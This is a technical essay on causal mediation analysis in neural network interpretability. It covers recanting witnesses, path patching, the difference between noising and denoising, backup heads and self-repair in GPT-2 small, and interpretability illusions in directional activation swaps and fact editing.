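Researchers often want to know how much of an effect travels along one particular path. In medicine, this can be impossible to learn even from unlimited experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) use the HIV drug AZT as an example in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. In their model, AZT affects survival directly and can also cause pneumonia and headaches, which patients treat with antibiotics and painkillers respectively. Pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers also affect survival, but headaches don't affect it directly.

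Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia must then take two values in the same patient: its value with AZT, which affects survival directly, and its value without AZT, which determines the antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness. The same question about painkillers requires only one value for headaches, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

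A variable R is a recanting witness if the treatment affects R along a path under study, and R affects the outcome along both a path under study and an excluded one. Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot identify the effect along the paths under study if such a variable exists. Experiments can identify this effect if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor affects two of the variables. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value.

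The proof compares two imaginary populations, each containing three equally common types of people. R is 1 for people who have some condition and 0 for people who don't.

| Type of person | Population 1, untreated → treated | Population 2, untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, two thirds of people have the condition without treatment and one third have it with treatment, so every experiment gives the same results in both. But treatment changes R for everyone in population 1 and for only a third of people in population 2. Suppose the untreated value of R reaches the outcome along one path and the treated value along another, and the outcome is certain if either value is 1 and otherwise has probability 1/2. The outcome then occurs with probability 1 in population 1 and 5/6 in population 2. The path effect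 depends on how often each pair of values occurs in the same person, and no one can observe both values in the same person.

In a network, researchers can observe R under both prompts of a pair by running the model on each. Path patching, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), uses these recorded values to isolate the connection between a sender, such as one attention head, and a chosen receiver later in the network. It starts with the original prompt and replaces the sender's output with its value on a new prompt, while holding the other attention heads at their original values. It saves the resulting input to the receiver, then runs the original prompt again, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one.

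*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used path patching on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. In one case, the logits received the layer 10 MLP's output from a new prompt, while layer 11 received that MLP's output from the original prompt. The MLP is therefore a recanting witness, but the researchers could still compute the effect.

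Ordinary activation patching usually contains recanting witnesses as well. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (Abécassis, Zenati et al., 2025) considers two mediators, M₁ and M₂, where M₂ affects both M₁ and the outcome. Data on people can identify the joint effect through both mediators and the part that passes through M₁ but not M₂. They cannot identify the whole effect through M₁, because M₂ would have to take two values at once. In a transformer, later layers and the output both read the residual stream. The value of a patched head in a late layer therefore depends on how earlier layers processed the source prompt, while those same layers still pass their base-run values to the output. In a study of people, the NIE of a mediator like this head could not be identified, but in a network one patched run is enough to measure it.

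The recanting-witness theorem limits what can be inferred from data, so it isn't an obstacle when researchers can compute every value, but they still have to interpret the resulting number. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids cross-world quantities by splitting the treatment into parts that a future trial could assign separately, as in Pearl's example of a drug reformulated to not cause headaches. Path patching makes these separate assignments in a network, but there may be no prompt that makes the layer 10 MLP send one value to the output and another to layer 11. The number is then correct for the patched network, and whether it explains the unedited one depends on whether later layers process the mixture of activations as they would process ordinary ones.

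### Long and sampled responses

These results also assume that rerunning a prompt reproduces everything, which is false when a model samples its words at random. Long responses are also harder to measure, because refusal, flattery and verse are properties of the whole response that no single logit difference captures.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method, generative causal mediation, handles the measurement problem by fixing the responses in advance. For each of three tasks they wrote 50 prompt pairs, such as a request to explain truth in prose and the same request in verse. The model answered each prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, so the process involved no randomness. They then ran the prose prompt, replaced one attention head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and scored the head by

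log π(verse response | prose prompt, patched head) − log π(prose response | prose prompt, patched head)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. As written, the formula doesn't subtract the same difference for the unpatched model. That difference is the same for every head, so the ranking is unaffected, but a head with no effect would not score zero.

They steered the highest-ranked heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, and a fourth model judged the responses. A response counted as a success only if it received top marks for showing the concept, staying relevant and being fluent. Averaged over tasks, models, steering methods and settings, the success rate was 40 percent for heads chosen by patching, 34 percent for heads chosen by probes and 27 percent for random heads. On some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked as well as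 steering the chosen heads. These results are good evidence that mediation scores help to find places to steer, but weaker evidence that the model normally produces verse through the chosen heads, since the final test was steering and edits to all the heads could also pass it.

The score also covers only two particular texts. It measures the probability of one exact poem, and a head could make verse more likely in general while making that poem less likely. The model also conditions each token's probability on the response so far, so the first line of the poem strongly favors continuing in verse, whatever the patched head does.

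In free generation, the text a model has already written is also a mediator, because an edit that changes the first sentence can affect every later sentence through that text. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports an example from Gemma-4-26B, a model that processes both images and text. Setting three attention heads to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual matching task to chance, but it scored 100 percent again when it wrote out its reasoning first. Patching had correctly identified heads needed for one-word answers, but those results would have given the wrong prediction for long answers.

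Random sampling brings back part of the cross-world problem. Suppose a model writes verse in two thirds of its responses without an edit and one third with it. Researchers can estimate both rates, and so the average effect, by sampling many times. To say what a particular response would have been without the edit, they have to pair the random draws of the two runs, for example by reusing the same random numbers. Different pairings can reproduce either population in the table above, so the edit might change every response or only a third of them. The model's weights don't determine which pairing is right. The average effect is the same under any pairing, but a path effect that combines text from both runs can depend on which pairing is used. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) cautions that when one value of a witness appears twice in a path effect, both uses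 refer to the same realized value. A researcher who sends one run's text along two routes therefore has to save and reuse it, because sampling again for the second route would measure a different effect.

### Stating the assumptions

Few interpretability papers list assumptions like these. Lin and Liu examined ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. One coder recorded what kind of claim each abstract made, whether the main text stated the assumptions behind it, and whether the paper tested any of them. The coder also checked for "validation metric substitution", Lin and Liu's term for offering a performance score in place of an assumption, such as treating a large patching effect as proof that the effect follows the model's usual route. None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in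 part. Five papers made this substitution without caveats, and three more made it with caveats.

Two more coders then assessed 30 papers. They found no dedicated section in any of them, and counted the substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. The coders often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it made the substitution, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

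Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and say the results don't estimate how common the problem is in the field. The larger audit has a more serious weakness, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract rarely shows what sections a paper contains, so the finding of zero in 30 adds little, even though Lin and Liu call it robust. The evidence about main texts comes from one coder's work on the ten papers.

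They propose that authors:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that identifies it;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one;
4. give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible contrary finding for each core assumption;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The fourth requirement is the most valuable because it calls for a test that can fail, whereas authors can copy a list of assumptions from one paper to the next. The proposal is less helpful for deciding which assumptions a claim needs. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. That assumption is necessary for a claim to have found the entire mechanism, but not for a claim about one head's NIE, which is exact however many other heads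 contribute.

Authors would do better to begin by specifying the variable, the edit, the prompts and the output measure, which together define the quantity of interest and are missing from the five requirements. The assumptions follow from these choices. In the agreement example, a researcher might claim that swapping the value along d at the final position reverses the verb preference on "author near the senators" prompts, and that the model normally uses d to choose the verb. Patching measures the reversal directly. The second claim also assumes that the swap works through the model's usual route. That claim would be wrong if the swap worked only by activating components that stay inactive when the model reads such sentences unedited.

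## Interactions between components and backup mechanisms

Replacing an attention head's whole output avoids the question of whether a chosen direction is labeled correctly. But the measured effect still depends on the state of the rest of the model, which differs between noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two methods can rank the same heads in almost unrelated orders.

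### Why noising and denoising disagree

Four runs are enough to compare the two methods for a component M:

| Rest of the model | M has its corrupted-input value | M has its clean-input value |
|---|---|---|
| Processes the corrupted input | Y(a′) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Processes the clean input | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a) |

Denoising compares the two entries in the top row, which gives PIE. Noising compares the two in the bottom row, which gives NIE. The interaction is the difference between them:

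interaction = NIE − PIE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

So NIE = PIE + interaction. The total effect is NIE + PDE, and substituting for NIE gives

TE = PIE + PDE + interaction

The interaction is the part of the total effect that arises only when M and the rest of the model switch to the clean input together.

Logic gates show how large the interaction can be. Let m be the component's value and b the signal that reaches the output by other routes. Both are 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input.

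| Output y | Neither clean | Only m clean | Only b clean | Both clean | PIE | NIE | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| m OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| m + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is m AND b, restoring m in a corrupted run has no effect because b is still 0, but corrupting m in a clean run changes the output from 1 to 0. If the output is m OR b, restoring m in a corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1, but corrupting m in a clean run has no effect because b is still 1. The total effect is 1 in both cases. For AND, it comes entirely from the interaction between m and b. For OR, m and b each have an individual effect of 1, and their interaction is −1.

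Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates to explain which components noising and denoising each find. Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate, and denoising finds both inputs to an OR gate. In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when several heads do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes incomplete accounts of a model's mechanism to OR gates, which standard methods often detect only in part. It proposes combining noising with denoising.

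### When the interaction is small

For values of 0 and 1, the AND of m and b is mb, and their OR is m + b − mb. The interaction comes entirely from the product term, so it equals the change in m times the change in b, with a plus sign for AND and a minus sign for OR. Halving the change in m would therefore halve the interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a general version for transformers:

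interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between M's outputs on the two inputs, and δ_B is the difference in the rest of the residual stream at that point. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures curvature, or how far the later computation departs from linearity. The interaction is therefore at most the product of the length of δ_M, the length of δ_B and the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if the input change leaves either M or the rest unaffected, or if the later computation adds the two contributions. In GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance as the patched activations of six heads were moved gradually from their clean to their corrupted values.

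The choice of prompts therefore affects how well the two methods agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by average NIE and by average PIE, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On two tasks whose prompts differ more, it was about 0.51 in GPT-2 small. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on one of these tasks and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the other. A researcher who checked only subject-verb agreement prompts would conclude that the two methods are interchangeable.

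Toy models can mislead in the same way. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use such models to test patching methods because they know in advance which components do what. Tracr gives each program variable its own orthogonal subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction arises only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the inputs, as when it compares two counts. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input pair. A method that confuses NIE with PIE could score perfectly on those 99 programs and still misrank components in a trained language model.

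### The circuit for indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on interactions comes from one task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small assigned the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. The task has become a standard test case, and Makelov and colleagues also found an example of a misleading subspace in it.

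*Interpretability in the Wild* traced the behavior back from the output to a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform the task. It contains 26 heads:

- Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has already occurred. Four induction heads provide the same signal with help from two previous token heads, which record at each position which token came before.
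- Four S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, "John") carry this signal to the final position, where it makes the next group attend less to "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference. The researchers speculated that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
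- Eight backup name mover heads mostly emerged only after the researchers had ablated the name movers.

The researchers ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that mention three different names instead of repeating one. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and labeled the eight strongest as backups. Four behave much like name movers, and the others attend to the names in different ways.

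The backups also showed that a circuit can reproduce a model's behavior and still be incomplete. If two identical mechanisms feed an OR gate, a circuit containing only one of them performs the task perfectly. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that performance drops by about the same amount in both. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 percent of the full model's original logit difference, so the circuit is still incomplete.

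### Measuring every head twice

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured NIE and PIE for all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each pair has a normal prompt and a corrupted one with three new, different names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | PIE | Interaction | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
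| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Patching L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the preference for "Mary" over "John" by 2.575, more than patching any other head does. Corrupting the same head in a clean run (noising) lowers this preference by only 0.294. L9H6 is the second most helpful head by denoising, but corrupting it in a clean run strengthens the preference for "Mary", so a researcher who relied on noising would class it among the most harmful heads in the model.

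L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite problem. They help later heads ignore the repeated name, and the name movers then copy the other one. In a denoising run, the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers can't copy "Mary" from it even with a perfect signal about which name to ignore. The measured PIE of L5H5 and L8H6 is therefore close to zero, even though the model needs them for the task.

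Neither ranking recovers the circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 by denoising include only one of them, L5H5. The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, PIE also varied so much across prompt pairs that its standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of its average.

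Corrupting the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so if the effects were additive, corrupting all 144 would have lowered it by 6.19. No single number describes how much those 118 heads contribute to the task, because they evidently help the model while the circuit is working but push it toward the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted. Corrupting them at that point raises the logit difference by 1.08.

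### Self-repair in other models

Other models also lose less than expected when researchers remove a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each attention layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. They then compared this with how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer. Ablation removes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers, so the logit should fall by at least the direct effect. It usually fell by less. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted word, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the loss in the logit.

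*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for them to form.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes ablation improved the prediction.

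Some of this repair happens without another component taking over. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure a rough indication. The figure also depends on the type of ablation, and zero ablation can change the stream's size especially strongly.

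Another part of self-repair comes from components that partly cancel earlier ones. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda count the other 0.7 as self-repair, but the ablation result is correct here, because the head's net contribution in the unedited model is 0.3. The head's direct effect of 1 overstates that contribution because it leaves out the neuron's response. In an OR gate, by contrast, ablating one component causes no loss even though that component could produce the whole output alone.

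In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair generally comes from opposition of this kind, which is already present before any ablation. They tested this by gradually changing a component from its normal value to its value on the opposite prompt and measuring how much later components supported the answer at each step. A backup that activates only when needed should not respond until the signal has fallen far enough. In four models judging statements true or false, most later components instead responded roughly in proportion to the change. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they changed two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. The responses of seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers fit a straight line, and all seven heads supported the right name more as the name movers' signal weakened. The negative name mover L10H7 had by far the steepest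 response.

The evidence supports a gradual response better than an exact straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested their lines on held-out values that lay between the values used for fitting, and in the true-or-false experiments a curve predicted them better than a line did. A gradual response is also compatible with redundancy. In the formula m + b − mb, raising b from 0 to 1 adds 1 − m to the output, so b's contribution grows steadily as m falls, without any switch.

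Backups aren't universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had identified in four models for distinguishing living from nonliving things, then repeated the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that could replace them, although it could have missed a backup spread over many components.

### A cause that makes no difference

A cause can seem to make no difference to its effect. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the break is overdetermined, and the window would still have broken if one of the stones had been missing. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that "overdetermination" usually covers causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. In preemption, one stone breaks the window and a second would have broken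 it a moment later. The window would still have broken without the first stone, even though only the first stone hit it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies these ideas to neural networks and classes backup heads as preemption. An OR gate with both inputs active is an example of overdetermination. In both cases, a component can carry the effect in the unedited model and still have an NIE of zero, so a head or direction may be a mediator even if ablating it changes nothing.

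Denoising works for the simple OR gate, but not in general. Consider y = (m OR b) AND c, where all three inputs go from 0 to 1. Corrupting m in a clean run doesn't change y, because b is still 1. Restoring m in a corrupted run doesn't change y either, because c is still 0. NIE, PIE and the interaction are therefore all zero, yet m contributes exactly as much as b. Only an experiment that changes m together with another input can reveal m's role.

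Preempted backups raise a related problem, because they may do nothing in the unedited model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in its activation, output derivative and the effect of ablating it alone. A zero effect correctly indicates that the backup doesn't mediate the behavior now, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know what will happen after removing the main mechanism. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, whereas ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest.

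### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against looking for a measurement without interaction, because each apparent remedy hides part of the mechanism. Denoising alone misses the heads that identify the repeated name. Using more similar prompts reduces the interaction, and when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But the two rankings agreed better partly because both prompts then contained a repeated name, so they no longer tested how the model identifies it. With these prompts, noising would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26.

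They recommend reporting the interaction alongside the effect. A positive value means a component helps more when the rest of the model processes the clean input, as in an AND gate, while a negative value means it helps less, as in an OR gate. A large value of either sign indicates that the ranking depends on the chosen prompts and that scores for single components may not predict the effect of ablating several together.

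The sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify a backup, though. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all resemble name movers and have negative interactions, but ablating the name movers hardly changed how much each mattered. L10H2 had an interaction of only −0.074, yet its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were ablated. A component's interaction combines its relationships with everything else in the model, and these can cancel, so researchers have to patch components jointly to separate them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for two MLP layers in the greater-than task, ablating one reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating the other by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

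For 144 heads and one prompt pair, reporting one interaction per head takes only 290 runs: 144 for noising, 144 for denoising, and two unedited. Measuring the interaction between every pair of heads takes another 10,296 runs per prompt pair. Measuring all interactions is infeasible, because the effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of their separate NIEs plus a term for every subset of two or more. The 26 heads of the circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³.

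Researchers can reduce the search by grouping heads with similar functions, since seven groups have only 128 subsets, but they must know the functions first. Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups with less computation. A researcher names the main components, measures the effect of ablating each other head before and after removing those components, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs per head on each prompt, plus two shared ones. Given a random backup and a random other head from GPT-2 small, the ranking put the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore depends on the researcher having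 already found the right main components, and noising can miss them, as it did when it ranked one of GPT-2 small's three name movers 142nd out of 144 heads.

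## Interventions that activate pathways the model does not normally use

Ablating the main mechanism can activate a dormant backup, but other edits can activate a dormant pathway while the main mechanism is still intact. The output may then exactly match the researcher's prediction. Swapping activations along a single direction is especially likely to cause this problem. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion, because the direction seems to carry a variable that the unedited model carries through another pathway.

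### How a mixed direction produces the predicted output

A swap along a direction can change the output only if the base and source runs have different values along it and later layers respond to those values. A direction can meet these conditions with two unrelated parts. Let u be a unit direction that changes with the input but that no later layer reads. Let d be a dormant direction at right angles to u, which later layers do read but which has the same value in both runs. An equal mixture of the two is

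v = (u + d)/√2

If the runs differ by g along u, they differ by g/√2 along v, so the swap adds

(g/√2)v = (g/2)u + (g/2)d

to the base activation. Later layers ignore the u part and respond to the d part. In effect, the swap steers along the dormant direction, and the unread direction determines how far. Neither part works alone, because no layer reads u and the two runs don't differ along d. Makelov and colleagues also proved that an equal mixture works best. If v makes an angle α with u, the shift along d is g·cos α·sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

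In the three-neuron network, whose output is 2·h2 + h3, the unread direction is h1 and the dormant one is h2, so the mixed direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for the base input x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the source input x = 5. They differ by 4 along h1 and don't differ along h2, so swapping the component along the mixed direction adds 2 to both h1 and h2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. Swapping h3, the neuron that carries x to the output, also gives 5, and the two swaps produce the same output for every pair of inputs.

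Several common tests would miss the problem. A probe can decode x perfectly from the mixed direction, because the value along it is x/√2, and DAS could give the direction a perfect score. One sign of the problem is that no input produces the activation (3, 2, 1), since h2 is always 0 and h1 always equals h3. Replacing both h1 and h2 with their values from the other input also exposes it. The activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, even though a direction within the plane of h1 and h2 seemed to carry the entire effect of x.

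### A misleading direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the circuit for indirect object identification. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of that circuit mainly pass the name mover heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The prompts in each pair differed only in that order, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary".

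One experiment used DAS to train two directions for name order at the last token, one in the hidden activation of layer 8's MLP and the other in the residual stream after layer 8. Both locations are between the heads that send the name-order signal and the heads that receive it. However, earlier tests of whole components had found no significant contribution from this MLP. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that didn't appear in training.

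An MLP layer allows a direct check for the illusion. The layer here has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output matrix converts their activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Any direction is the sum of a part that the matrix sends to zero and an orthogonal part that affects the output. If a swap works by mixing a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant one, swapping along only the part that affects the output should achieve little.

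| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

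A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Swapping only the learned MLP direction cut the logit difference almost in half, but swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to first order, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping the whole. By this approximation, swapping the rest of the MLP activation must increase the logit difference by about 55 percentage points.

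The other measurements also fit the illusion. The read and unread parts had lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to an equal mixture. In ordinary runs, the unread part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the read part. Before the swap, the MLP's contribution along the direction that the name movers read depended only weakly on name order, but afterwards it depended strongly on it.

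Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search with random weights in place of the MLP's own. To keep the model's text sensible, they left the real MLP running and added only the change that a swap caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the original, so the direction probably exists more because of where the MLP sits than because of anything it learned. They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the hidden neurons pick up the signal from the stream and the output matrix can write in nearly any direction.

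The result was much better in the residual stream. Every direction there is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as read only the part of the learned direction that the three name movers use to compute their queries. These heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. Removing the unread part hardly weakened the swap's effect. The researchers also computed, without DAS, the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as expected from the known circuit.

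Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking the result by means other than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) adds the precaution of choosing subspaces that vary independently of one another rather than those with the largest effect. In the three-neuron network, the values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so a search for independent subspaces would not separate the two directions.

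### Editing facts where the model doesn't store them

Similar reasoning may explain a puzzle about changing a model's stored facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. This method scrambles the token vectors of the fact's subject, restores clean activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which changes one MLP layer's output matrix.

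On average, ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. Edits were no more successful where tracing had placed the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. Scores so close to the maximum leave little variation to explain within a layer, but the result also held for other measures of success, another model and another dataset. Tracing was slightly more informative when the task was to force the right answer from a scrambled subject, but it explained only 3 percent more of the variation.

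Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact, and that a successful edit may add no evidence about this location because it only shows where a change can override the fact.

ROME adds a matrix abᵀ to the MLP's output matrix, which adds a multiple of a to the layer's output in proportion to the hidden activation's component along b. Makelov and colleagues propose that an edit along a single direction can do nearly the same thing if the direction combines a part that affects the MLP's output with a dormant part that does not. The dormant part accounts for most of the activation's measured value along the direction, and the other part changes the output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found single-direction edits that closely matched ROME's. When they removed the dormant part,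 the edits achieved less than 0.1 percent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

They also trained DAS directions to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", taking the replacement value from a prompt about the Colosseum. These swaps often succeeded, while swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. An edit can work by creating a new pathway, so these results don't undermine ROME as a way to change facts. However, a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

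Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a comparison with random locations can also mislead. An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then steered those heads to make answers more truthful. With that steering method, the chosen heads clearly outperformed random sets of 16. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads had originally done better because the steering method was a weak edit that suited them, since the same activations had determined both the heads and the steering directions.

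### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions are real facts about distributed representations, and that the check for read and unread parts would also reject good explanations. Their example is h3 in the three-neuron network. The output reads only the combination 2·h2 + h3, so the read part of h3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the unread part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the read part in the swap formula raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which keeps 20 percent of the effect, so the check would classify h3 as an illusion even though it is the neuron that carries x.

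The calculation leaves the read part at its reduced length, about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length one in the name-order experiment. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example it removes the problem, because the swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Even so, the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network whose output reads only one direction. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same read part after rescaling, so it passes as well, and without rescaling it keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as h3. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which reads up to 768 dimensions. The objection still has force for the fact-editing test, which did leave the read part at its reduced length.

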